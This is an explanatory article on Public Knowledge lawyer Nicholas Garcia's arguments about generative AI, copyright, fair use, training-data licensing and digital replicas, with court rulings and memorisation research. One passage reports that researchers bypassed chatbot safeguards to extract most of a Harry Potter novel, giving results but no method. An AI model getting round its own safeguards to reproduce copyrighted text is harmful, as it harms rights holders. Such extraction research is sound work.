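# Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge on generative AI, copyright and open models

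## Nicholas Garcia, Public Knowledge and the copyright background

Nicholas P. Garcia is an American lawyer and senior policy counsel at Public Knowledge, a non-profit technology policy group in Washington, DC. He works on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, music or code on request. He argues that existing US law allows developers to train these systems on copyrighted works without permission, and that new licensing and likeness rights would mainly benefit large companies. AI companies make much the same argument about training. The rest of his programme, which suits them less, calls for liability for developers, an expert federal regulator, and public money for AI that no single company controls.

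### Career

Garcia took a BA in philosophy and an MA in ethics and society at Fordham University in New York, then a law degree at Georgetown. He interned at Public Knowledge before joining the Bronx County District Attorney's Office, where he prosecuted cybercrime, fraud, grand larceny and organised crime, and later returned to Public Knowledge as a staff member. These details come from his speaker biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' network. The society notes that speakers usually supply their own biographies, and the same text appears elsewhere, so this is in effect Garcia's own account, though nothing in it looks contentious.

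Garcia was policy counsel in October 2023, and an old staff page at Public Knowledge still describes him that way. By July 2024 Public Knowledge was quoting him as senior policy counsel. He signed Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) as senior policy counsel on 31 July 2026, and Library Futures' *Nicholas P. Garcia*, a profile for its 2026 research network, gives the same title.

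Garcia is also a founding organiser of the Public AI Network, according to *Nick Garcia*, his contributor page at Tech Policy Press. Public AI means computing power, data and models that are publicly funded, accessible and accountable. In *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, Garcia (2025) cites the network's white paper when he asks the federal government to invest in public AI.

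### Public Knowledge and its funders

Public Knowledge says its purpose is to promote free expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. It regularly works on copyright reform, as well as broadband, net neutrality, platform regulation and AI. Its staff file comments with federal agencies, publish analysis and run public campaigns. In one campaign, the group asks Congress to create a digital regulator. In another, it opposes the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill that would let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms for payment.

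Several of the companies with the most at stake in the copyright dispute help fund this work. Public Knowledge reports on its funding page that most of its revenue comes from charitable foundations and that it caps any one corporation's giving at 10 percent of its annual budget. In 2024, the Ford Foundation, the Democracy Fund, an anonymous donor and a class-action settlement each provided $300,000 or more. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each gave at least $100,000 but less than $300,000, and Amazon gave at least $25,000.

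The four big AI developers together gave Public Knowledge at least $400,000 and less than $1.2 million. A 2023 tax filing by Public Knowledge shows gross receipts of $4,158,416. The years don't match, and receipts are not a budget, but on those figures the four supplied roughly a tenth to three tenths of the money. The 10 percent cap doesn't limit their combined share because it applies to each company, not to an industry.

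Public Knowledge also receives money from the other side, though less of it. Netflix gave at least $100,000, Disney $10,000 and the Writers Guild of America West at least $5,000. The Ford Foundation approved a further $900,000 over two years in April 2025. That grant is for general support, so Public Knowledge can decide how to spend it.

There is some evidence that funding does not explain Public Knowledge's position on copyright. The group welcomed the Google Books ruling in October 2015, when a federal appeals court held that Google could scan millions of books for a search tool without permission. OpenAI did not yet exist, so its donations cannot have produced the group's generous view of fair use. This history is weaker evidence about Google's influence, because Google won the case. But the group does criticize Google on competition policy, at least. In 2026 it was promoting the argument,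 made in an article, that weak antitrust remedies had given the company an advantage in AI. A reader can reasonably treat the funding as a reason to check the copyright arguments carefully, but not to ignore them.

### The main documents

Most of what Garcia has written on AI consists of filings, which are formal responses to a federal agency's request for views. In a filing, counsel speaks for the organisation. Even the 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan, which bears his name alone, uses "we" throughout and sets out what Public Knowledge wants. His name identifies the responsible lawyer, and the text should not be read as his private opinion. Joint filings are even weaker evidence of what he personally thinks, because every signatory organisation has to accept the wording.

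The series begins with Garcia and Rose's *Comments of Public Knowledge* (2023), on copyright. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) discussed open models for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Public Knowledge then published *AI and Digital Replicas* (2025), a one-page guide to the harms caused by realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. In February 2026 Garcia published an article with Luke Hogg, director of technology policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (Just Security, *Luke Hogg*, author page). Hogg came there from FreedomWorks, a conservative advocacy group, so the pairing crosses the usual political lines.

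| Date | Addressee | Subject | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | US Copyright Office | Generative AI and copyright | Garcia and Rose |
| 27 March 2024 | NTIA | AI models with widely available weights | Garcia and colleagues (John Bergmayer and Elise Phillips) |
| 2024–2025 | General readers | Digital replicas (a series) | Public Knowledge for the February 2025 guide |
| 15 March 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the federal networking research office | The AI Action Plan | Garcia alone |
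| February 2026 | General readers | New rights proposed in response to AI | Garcia and Luke Hogg |
| 31 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A proposed policy on "accuracy" in AI systems | Garcia, Bergmayer, Matt Lane and Archer Amon, for Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF |

Fight for the Future campaigns against surveillance and censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital civil liberties group. Garcia also speaks for Public Knowledge in press statements. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, he called it "action without vision or direction" in Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*.

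The organisation's thinking has continued to change since the July 2026 filing. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), which Garcia did not co-write, his colleague Lisa Macpherson and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of that name, argue that AI has broken the exchange on which the open web rested, in which creators supplied content and platforms sent back credit and visitors. They still want to preserve fair use, but they are franker about what publishers have lost than Garcia was in his early filings.

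### Copyright and fair use

Copyright begins automatically when someone writes down or records an original work. The US Copyright Act gives the owner the exclusive rights to copy the work, adapt it (for example, by translating it or making a novel into a film), distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly. Anyone else needs permission or a legal exception to do these things, but not to do something the Act doesn't list, such as reading a book. Copyright covers only an author's particular expression, so nobody owns a plot idea, a fact or a general style.

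AI training involves copying, one of the items on this list, because a developer cannot train a model on a novel without having a digital copy of it at some point.

The main exception the developers rely on is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed uses. The Act requires courts to consider four factors. For example, a newspaper critic might rely on fair use when quoting two paragraphs from a 300-page novel to show that the dialogue is wooden.

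1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The critic quotes in order to criticise, which is not why the novelist wrote the passage. Courts call a use transformative when it has a further purpose or different character from the original, and they look on it kindly. The newspaper charges its readers, which counts a little the other way.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction sits closer to the core of copyright than a technical report does, so this factor favours the novelist.
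3. The amount used, and how important that part is. Two paragraphs out of 300 pages is very little. It would look worse if they gave away the ending.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. Nobody reads the review in place of the novel. A savage review may well wreck sales, but courts disregard that loss, because it comes from persuading readers and not from supplying them with a replacement.

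The easy cases are the critic, who wins, and a person who posts the whole novel online for free, who loses. In cases between these, judges weigh the factors together without a formula, and two careful judges can reach different results on similar facts.

The critic's case also shows the kind of harm the market factor traditionally covers, which lawyers call market substitution. The new use replaces the original, so the owner loses the sale. Copyright owners have lately pressed a broader theory called market dilution. Under this theory, large numbers of AI-written novels could count as harm to the novelists whose books were used in training, even if no AI novel copies a line from their books. Whether the law recognises that harm is in dispute.

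### Training, weights and output

Garcia and Rose divide the making of an AI system into dataset creation, model training and deployment, and point out that different organisations may handle each stage. A university group might assemble a dataset that a company later trains on. Some datasets contain full copies of the works, while others, such as LAION-5B, are indexes of links to images on the web, which whoever trains the model has to download.

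In simplified terms, software trains a language model by first splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", the model might give "mat" a probability of 0.10 after "the cat sat on the". The training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. It then adjusts the numbers inside the model very slightly to lower the score. If "mat" now gets 0.12, the score drops to about 2.12. Repeating this across a very large amount of text makes the model good at continuing sentences that were not in its training data. Image generators learn a different task, often removing noise from an image, but they are also trained by repeatedly measuring the error and adjusting the model in a similar way.

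The weights are the numbers that the program adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and together they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights, some fairly ordinary code and a big enough computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. Garcia and colleagues compare releasing only the weights to releasing freeware, which people can run without seeing the source code.

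After this process, a model is not much use as an assistant. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF describe the next stage, post-training, in which developers teach the model to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and keep to a consistent personality. In one common method, developers collect people's preferences between possible answers and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones.

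Then comes deployment. A user types a prompt, and the model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Engineers call this inference. The model does not consult its training data while it runs. (Many current chatbots do search the web as they answer, but that is a separate act, with copyright questions of its own.)

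Garcia and Rose told the Copyright Office that a work used in training "is not reproduced or stored in the model". This is a fair description of the design, since the weights contain no archive of texts, but it goes too far as a description of every result. Models sometimes retain a passage or picture closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers call this memorisation, and it happens most with material that appears many times in the training data. Garcia and Rose also wrote that removing one work's influence from a finished model was generally impossible without retraining, which can be extremely expensive. An author who objects after training therefore has little hope of having that influence fully removed.

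A copyright lawyer can look for a copy in the dataset, the computer's memory during training, the weights, and the output. A developer might have a good defence for one of these copies and a poor defence for another.

### What the Copyright Office can decide

The Register of Copyrights heads the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The Office registers copyright claims and can refuse them, for instance when a picture has no human author. It also studies problems and recommends laws. Only Congress can amend the Copyright Act, and only the courts can settle whether a particular company's training was fair use.

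In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) asked the public about the use of copyrighted works in AI training, transparency, and the legal status of AI output. Garcia and Rose submitted a comment in response. The Office then published its conclusions in stages. Its first report, on digital replicas, concluded that "new federal legislation is urgently needed", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report*. Its report on training appeared in pre-publication form on 9 May 2025. The Office declined to give a single answer on training, saying the outcome would depend on which works a developer used, where it got them, what it wanted them for and how it controlled the outputs. The report is nonbinding, as the law firm Mintz (2025) pointed out, so judges may adopt its reasoning or ignore it.

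A year later the Register still had no firm recommendation for Congress on AI training. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that she described fair use rulings as unpredictable and divergent, and thought the developing licensing markets might reduce the uncertainty. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, feared that if Congress waited, the courts would establish a rule it never intended, as he believes they did with the test for what can be patented.

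The executive branch has been more direct. In September 2026, Walled Culture reported in *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* that the government had sided with OpenAI on fair use in a key copyright case. The government's argument carries weight but, like the Office's report, does not bind the judge.

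## Why Garcia holds that AI training is lawful

Garcia's fullest legal case for training is the comment that he and Meredith Filak Rose sent the Copyright Office on 30 October 2023. They argue that building a training dataset is fair use and that training a model on that dataset does not infringe copyright. If a court finds that training does infringe, they argue that it would still qualify as fair use. No US court had ruled on these questions when they wrote. Since then, two trial judges have ruled on generative models and an appeals court has ruled on a different kind of AI.

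### The argument in the 2023 comment

Garcia's argument depends heavily on distinguishing dataset creation, training and deployment. Copyright owners have their best evidence at the dataset stage, where somebody copies whole books or pictures onto a disk. Garcia and Rose admit that a dataset can look like the obvious target for a lawsuit, since the copying is "simple, clear cut", but they defend this copying with two precedents.

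Google won the Google Books case because it used its scans for a search tool and showed readers only snippets. Garcia and Rose see training datasets the same way, because their makers have processed the works for a new use and nobody downloads a dataset to read the novels in it.

Their other precedent is Sega v. Accolade (1992). Accolade copied Sega's software and took it apart to learn what a game needed to run on the Sega Genesis console, then sold its own games for the machine. The court allowed the copying as a step towards new, non-infringing work. Garcia and Rose conclude from such cases that preliminary copying to learn is fair use even if the final product is commercial and competes directly with the copyright owner. This is the most ambitious claim in their comment, and it has held up least well since.

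They argue that training does not need a fair use defence, because reading a book is not one of a copyright holder's exclusive rights and a training program does something similar, working on ideas, patterns and functional elements that nobody can own. They respond to the objection that training involves copying by saying that any lasting copy is made at the dataset stage, and that training itself involves only the fleeting copying that happens when anyone opens a web page.

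This argument depends heavily on where one stage ends and the next begins. LAION-5B, for example, is a dataset of links, so the copying happens at the training stage. The judges in the three main US rulings all asked whether the copying was fair use, and courts have not taken up the idea that training needs no defence. Even the Justice Department accepts that training "involves making copies of the works", in a September 2026 brief supporting OpenAI that The Intercept published as *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

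So the fallback argument, fair use, matters more. Garcia and Rose argue that the purpose of training is transformative because it extracts patterns to build something new, and they note that much of it is non-commercial research. They accept that many of the works are creative, which would normally help the owner, but say training does not use their expressive content. They concede that developers may use whole works, but reply that the resulting product "retains nothing of the training data". On market harm, they say a model does not replace the works it learned from. Their reply about the use of whole works depends on a claim about how models work, and their other arguments are weaker without that claim.

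### Whether a model contains its training works

In Andersen v. Stability AI, a group of artists sued the makers of two image generators and described training as a way of storing pictures in compressed form. Garcia and Rose reject that description for two reasons. First, they say an ideal model could not reproduce its training material with any reliable fidelity. This is a design goal, and they allow elsewhere in their comment that flaws in a system might lead to infringement. Second, they argue that the model is too small to hold the images it was trained on. The weights of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, take up 4 GB, while the images in LAION-2B, the dataset behind it, take up around 80,000 GB.

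That is a ratio of 1 to 20,000. If the dataset has roughly 2 billion images, as its name suggests, the sums are:

- average size of an image: 80,000 GB ÷ 2 billion = 40 KB
- weights available per image: 4 GB ÷ 2 billion = 2 bytes
- average images that would fit in 4 GB: 4 GB ÷ 40 KB = 100,000

Garcia and Rose are right that the model cannot hold the whole collection, because nobody can store a picture in two bytes. But two bytes is an average, and a model with the same average could retain a few thousand pictures rather well and almost nothing of the rest. The average therefore does not show whether the model has retained any particular picture.

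There was already evidence of this when they wrote. In January 2023, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion itself in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They concentrated on the 350,000 images with the most duplicates in the training data, generated 175 million pictures, and found 109 near-copies. At 40 KB each, those 109 images would take up about a thousandth as much space as the weights. The yield was tiny even though they had chosen images likely to be copied, but the model did reproduce some of its training data.

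Books fare worse, partly because text is so compact that a whole novel can take less than half a megabyte. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, or about 140 GB at two bytes each, and Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, perhaps 60,000 GB of text. The ratio of weights to training text is therefore roughly 1 to 430.

*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely various models were to produce the exact wording of 50-token passages from books. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much more of a few famous ones. It had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce a passage at least half the time, compared with 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. Mark Lemley,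 a Stanford law professor, was one of the researchers, and Garcia and Rose cite an earlier article of his, *Fair Learning*, in support of their overall conclusion.

Commercial chatbots have filters that open-weight models lack, but the filters don't always work. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the same Harry Potter novel from four commercial chatbots. They got 95.8 percent of it nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards first with Claude and GPT-4.1. The text had to come from the models' weights, though all four models are old now and an ordinary user would not extract a whole novel this way by accident.

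Courts in Europe have split on whether this amounts to copying. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's survey of rulings, *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), quotes the finding that lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models". A week earlier, in a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy. The US Copyright Office took a position between the two in its May 2025 report on training, saying that weights can count as a copy of a work if the model has retained a substantial amount of the work's protected expression. None of this binds American judges, but a lawyer could no longer safely tell them, as a general rule, that models retain nothing of the works they were trained on.

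### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

The first American rulings on generative AI showed that Garcia's conclusion can hold without that premise. Two federal judges in northern California issued them on 23 and 25 June 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* (2025).

In Bartz, authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Judge William Alsup considered each use of their books separately. He assumed for the ruling that the models had memorised the books, but still found that training was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He cared about whether the service delivered infringing text to the public, and the authors had not claimed that it did.

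Alsup was much harsher about how Anthropic had obtained some of the books. It had downloaded pirated copies to build a permanent library. Pirating a book that was available to buy was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", he wrote, even if the company used the copy for training at once and then threw it away. The authors later secured a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. LexisNexis describes it as the largest known copyright payout in US history. Anthropic was paying for the piracy, since it had already won on training, but the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review that win.

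The piracy finding exposes a gap in the 2023 comment. Garcia and Rose defended datasets partly by arguing that they generally came from publicly accessible information. That description is accurate for a web crawl but doesn't fit a pirate library well.

Kadrey, the second case, was brought by Richard Kadrey and other authors against Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. He also found that Meta's model would not reproduce more than 50 tokens, a few dozen words, from any of the plaintiffs' books, and that it reproduced that much only 60 percent of the time, even with prompts designed to elicit the text. This is consistent with the research on memorisation, which also found almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama, though the evidence would have been different for J.K. Rowling's books.

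Both judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm because they considered the argument circular. Anyone who copies without permission could have paid for permission instead, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the owner would always win the fourth factor. The Copyright Office disagrees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. So does the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing copyright owners, in a brief opposing OpenAI. It can cite a 1994 case against Texaco, in which the federal appeals court for New York counted lost licence fees for photocopied journal articles. That case is a problem for the defence because the OpenAI litigation is in New York.

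Public Knowledge's *Courts Agree* treats the two decisions as a vindication. The text names no author, so it is evidence of the organisation's view, not Garcia's. Public Knowledge finds that the decisions agree on four points: training is transformative, outputs are what matter, owners have no right to a market in training licences, and piracy does not make later training unfair. It warns that fair use rulings depend heavily on their facts. It also argues that the wins are stronger because they came before trial, when a judge has to read disputed facts in favour of the authors who sued.

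That last point fits Bartz but is weaker for Kadrey, where the authors lost because they had barely argued the issue Chhabria thought decisive. He wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of poor lawyering. A headline announcing that the courts agree therefore overstates the rulings. The judge in Bartz accepted most of Garcia's case. Chhabria accepted his argument on the first factor but suggested that better-prepared authors could win on the fourth.

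### Market dilution

The authors had neglected the issue of market dilution. Courts normally ask whether one later work could replace one original. Chhabria thought that comparison missed what was new about language models, which can produce enormous numbers of competing books. If cheap AI novels displace human ones, people have less incentive to write. He expected generic romances and spy novels to suffer more than books by famous authors. He also acknowledged that no case had ever been decided on this kind of indirect harm.

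The Copyright Office had reached a similar view the month before. It admitted that it was in uncharted territory, but pointed out that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market, without limiting that to sales lost to look-alikes. The Office reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones used in training.

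Alsup had already rejected the dilution theory. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a lot of competing books. Chhabria answered that one person with a language model can produce far more competing works than any classroom could. Public Knowledge sides with Alsup and calls dilution a "fringe and unsubstantiated theory". It relies on the Supreme Court's statement in Warhol (2023) that the fourth factor concerns actual or potential substitution.

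The Justice Department made the most detailed attack, in the brief that The Intercept published. Its lawyers call Chhabria's analysis "deeply flawed" because he treated training and output as one continuous use. They argue that "LLM training is its own use", which reveals nothing to the public and so cannot replace anything, and that courts should deal with infringing outputs separately. They also argue that an output does not do the relevant kind of harm merely by belonging to the same genre, since nobody owns a genre. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and the lawyers say that on Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. They also urge the court not to defer to the Copyright Office's report.

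Garcia's side has the stronger argument on precedent. Copyright has never protected novelists from competition by other novelists, and a rule against dilution would be hard to confine to AI. Garcia's side is weaker on the facts, because Garcia and Rose themselves warned in 2023 that generative AI would let big entertainment companies "flood an already-crowded market with low-cost alternatives". They accept that the harm is coming but deny that copyright is the right remedy, and prefer competition policy, labour law and a stronger safety net. That position is coherent, but it means they can't give Chhabria the easiest reply, that the flood is imaginary, and the next authors to sue could support their claim with sales figures.

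### The ROSS appeal and the cases still open

The Justice Department makes an argument similar to Garcia's, that courts should treat training as a separate stage and judge it without regard to what the finished product does. The first federal appeals court to consider AI training was not persuaded to take this approach.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, framing the questions with Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of points of law. Customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. On 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use.

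The court focused on the product rather than the training. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, it reasoned that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best". It also distinguished both of Garcia and Rose's precedents. Google Books had a different purpose from the books it scanned and could help to sell them. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to reach the functional parts that nobody owned. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker.

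ROSS's loss weakens the broad rule in the 2023 comment, because ROSS copied to teach a machine, displayed none of what it copied and sold a competing product. A narrower rule survives, under which the copying must be necessary and the product must do something different from the original. Makers of general-purpose chatbots can probably meet the second condition for novels, but may find it harder for news, where a chatbot's answer can serve the same purpose as the article.

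The ruling's reach is uncertain. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the argument that ROSS's system was not generative, that headnotes are not very creative, and that ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than the big AI developers compete with authors. The Third Circuit itself called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Copyright owners see broader implications, as in the article by the Copyright Alliance's Madigan (2026) titled *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Supporters of fair use see them too and are unhappy about them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to the doctrine.

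US courts had still not settled the question on 5 November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). One of two cases that could soon affect it is a suit by music publishers over Anthropic's use of song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee heard argument on 21 October without ruling, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported. She seemed open to Anthropic's fair-use defence that day, but at a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

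The other is the OpenAI litigation before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, where the last written arguments were due on 6 November under a timetable set in March. The Google Books decision binds him because it came from the appeals court above his own, but the Third Circuit's decision does not. Both sides say the Google Books decision supports them.

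## Proposed rights over training data and digital replicas

Even if judges keep finding that training is fair use, copyright owners can ask Congress for a new right to be paid, as news publishers already have. Performers want a federal right over digital replicas. Garcia opposes the main proposals on both subjects for much the same reason. He expects any right that people can trade to end up benefiting the companies best placed to buy it.

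### Who gains from training licences

In January 2026, nearly 1,000 artists signed a *New York Times* advertisement that called generative AI theft and urged developers to negotiate licences. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes the Authors Guild and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), organised the advertisement. Hogg and Garcia (2026) replied the next month in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* that if Congress treated training as theft, the largest companies on both sides would be the likely winners.

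Their article leaves some steps of the argument implicit, but they are easy to fill in. A developer that needs permission has to find the owners, bargain with them and pay them, which raises the cost of entering the market. Large technology companies can absorb that cost. They would rather sign one contract with the owner of a huge catalogue than thousands with individual novelists, so most of the money goes to record labels, news groups and picture libraries. Start-ups and researchers can't afford the data, and small publishers and working artists have too little to sell on their own. In the 2023 comment, Garcia and Rose promise to explain what is wrong with licensing in their answer to the Copyright Office's Question 13, but the comment contains no such answer.

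The deals signed so far fit much of this account. According to Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, platforms and publishers had made more than 100 deals by February 2025, covering over 700 news brands. OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth $250 million over five years, and Google's with Reddit $60 million a year. No university lab can pay that much for one source of text. For the biggest developers, licensing is a small expense. Publishers hope the licensing market will reach $30 billion within a decade, about 0.4 percent of the $7 trillion that AI infrastructure may cost over the same period.

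ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that only the largest content owners can negotiate directly with AI companies. Owners can also refuse to license their content at any price. According to EFF, ROSS had first asked Westlaw for a licence, and Westlaw refused.

The claim that creators would see little of the money is harder to show. Tori Noble of EFF points to streaming, where Google reportedly paid one music label more than $400 million and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 percent stake, yet labels often failed to share such payments with artists. Her evidence comes from an earlier technology in one industry, and a novelist who kept her rights might receive a larger share.

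Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the opposite argument about entrenchment. According to the copyright blog Copyhype, he argues that nobody can price content without property rights, so independent producers struggle to raise money and integrated firms that fund content from other revenue gain an advantage. For example, a company with a search engine and a video site can manage without charging for content more easily than a magazine can.

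A witness for news publishers told a Senate hearing in 2024 that if Congress declared training not to be fair use, collective rights organisations would emerge to simplify licensing, as they had in music. Public Knowledge takes this possibility more seriously than Hogg and Garcia do. It is exploring extended collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates for every owner in a class, such as news publishers, except those who opt out. A small newspaper would get paid without hiring negotiators, and a start-up would sign one contract. Public Knowledge also concedes that the number and size of existing deals undermine the claim that licensing is too cumbersome.

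The entrenchment argument is therefore strongest against exclusive one-to-one contracts, which companies are already signing without any law requiring them to. Macpherson and Tumadóttir warned in October 2026 that developers were using these contracts to restrict access to data that used to be more widely available. The argument is much weaker against a collective licence whose fees rise with a developer's revenue. Hogg and Garcia would leave room for "all forms of compensation" while opposing mandates, so they could accept such a scheme if it were voluntary. But a developer who expects to win on fair use has little reason to join unless membership also protects it from lawsuits, as Public Knowledge suggests it might.

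### Consent, opt-outs and disclosure

In 2023 the Copyright Office asked whether developers should need a copyright owner's consent before training on a work. Garcia and Rose say no, for both commercial and non-commercial uses. They think a consent rule would be unworkable, because a training set contains far more works than anyone could clear in advance, and that it would restrict training by default. An opt-out allows training unless the owner objects.

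They don't want the law to require opt-outs either. They think training doesn't infringe copyright, so a legal veto over it would give owners more rights than copyright does. They also worry about statutory damages, which under US copyright law are normally at least $750 per infringed work. A developer that overlooked a million opt-outs could owe $750 million. A careful company would buy licences to avoid that risk, so the opt-out would in practice become a licensing requirement.

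Garcia and Rose prefer voluntary, machine-readable flags like robots.txt, the file that tells web crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone. Creators could object before training, or afterwards to prevent further use. The flags would apply only to AI training, so search engines and web archives would not be affected. They want a separate enforcement system outside copyright, but don't say who would run it.

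That omission matters because crawlers often ignore voluntary flags. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite TollBit's finding that 30 percent of web scrapes violated robots.txt. TollBit has an interest in the problem because it sells publishers tools for charging crawlers, but publishers evidently also doubt that crawlers will comply. Public Knowledge reports that by January 2025 more than 88 percent of leading US news outlets were blocking AI crawlers. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, has begun to block unauthorised AI crawlers by default. Its policy is close to the consent rule that Garcia rejected, except that a private company enforces it. Public Knowledge now favours a law that would make crawlers identify themselves, which goes further than the 2023 comment did.

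Garcia and Rose ask for more disclosure than AI companies want to give. They say developers should aim to publish their full training data, mainly so that outsiders can look for bias and privacy problems. They think publishing the data would burden a small developer less than writing reports, and they would allow summaries where the data is sensitive. They oppose requiring developers to notify each copyright owner, because nobody could identify them all.

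The proposal works well for a dataset of web links. If the dataset contains whole novels, publishing it would give everyone copies of the novels, which is a much clearer infringement than training on them. Publishing a list of titles would avoid this problem and still let authors check whether a developer had used their books.

IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reports that artists lobbied for the TRAIN Act in April 2026. The bill would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. Public Knowledge opposes it on the grounds that it would invite nuisance lawsuits. But full public disclosure would give copyright owners the same information with less effort, so Public Knowledge can only be objecting to the subpoena procedure.

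### A short right for AI-assisted works

Garcia and Rose thought it worth exploring a limited new right for works that people make with AI, whose machine-made parts get no copyright. Protection might last 5 or 10 years from publication, perhaps with an option to renew. Registration would be quicker and cheaper than for copyright, and owners could seek limited damages from the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal. Garcia and Rose believed that something like this would serve many human creators better than full copyright, which lasts for decades after they die.

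In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office concluded that existing law was adequate and that nobody had made the case for a separate right in AI-generated material. Under its approach, a person owns the parts they created and any creative selection or arrangement, but prompts alone generally give too little control over the output to make someone its author.

Both sides accept that copyright needs a human author. Garcia and Rose were more worried about how to separate human from machine contributions to a single work in practice, which the Copyright Office leaves to case-by-case judgment. But Garcia and Rose's solution, a right that is cheap to obtain, would also protect the large volume of low-cost AI material they fear from big entertainment companies.

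### Three kinds of harm from digital replicas

The Copyright Office's July 2024 report on digital replicas recommended a federal right for everyone, which people could license but not sell. Public Knowledge responded with a three-part series. *Digital Replicas, Part I* distinguishes three kinds of harm, *Part II* proposes remedies, and *Part III* compares them with bills in Congress.

| Harm | Example | Main remedies proposed | Preferred bill |
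|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | An advertiser clones an actor's voice without permission | One federal rule based on existing publicity or trademark law, with safeguards against exploitative contracts | Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA) |
| Dignitary | Someone makes fake sexual images of a real person | Prompt removal, and a right to sue that ordinary people can afford to use | DEFIANCE Act |
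| Democratic | A fake President Biden discourages people from voting in New Hampshire | Disclosure in political advertising, ways to authenticate genuine footage, and a platform regulator | None |

The division is useful because a remedy for one harm can make another worse. A victim of fake sexual images needs a platform to remove them at once and check the claim later. If the same procedure covers all images, a politician can get a real but embarrassing recording removed by calling it fake.

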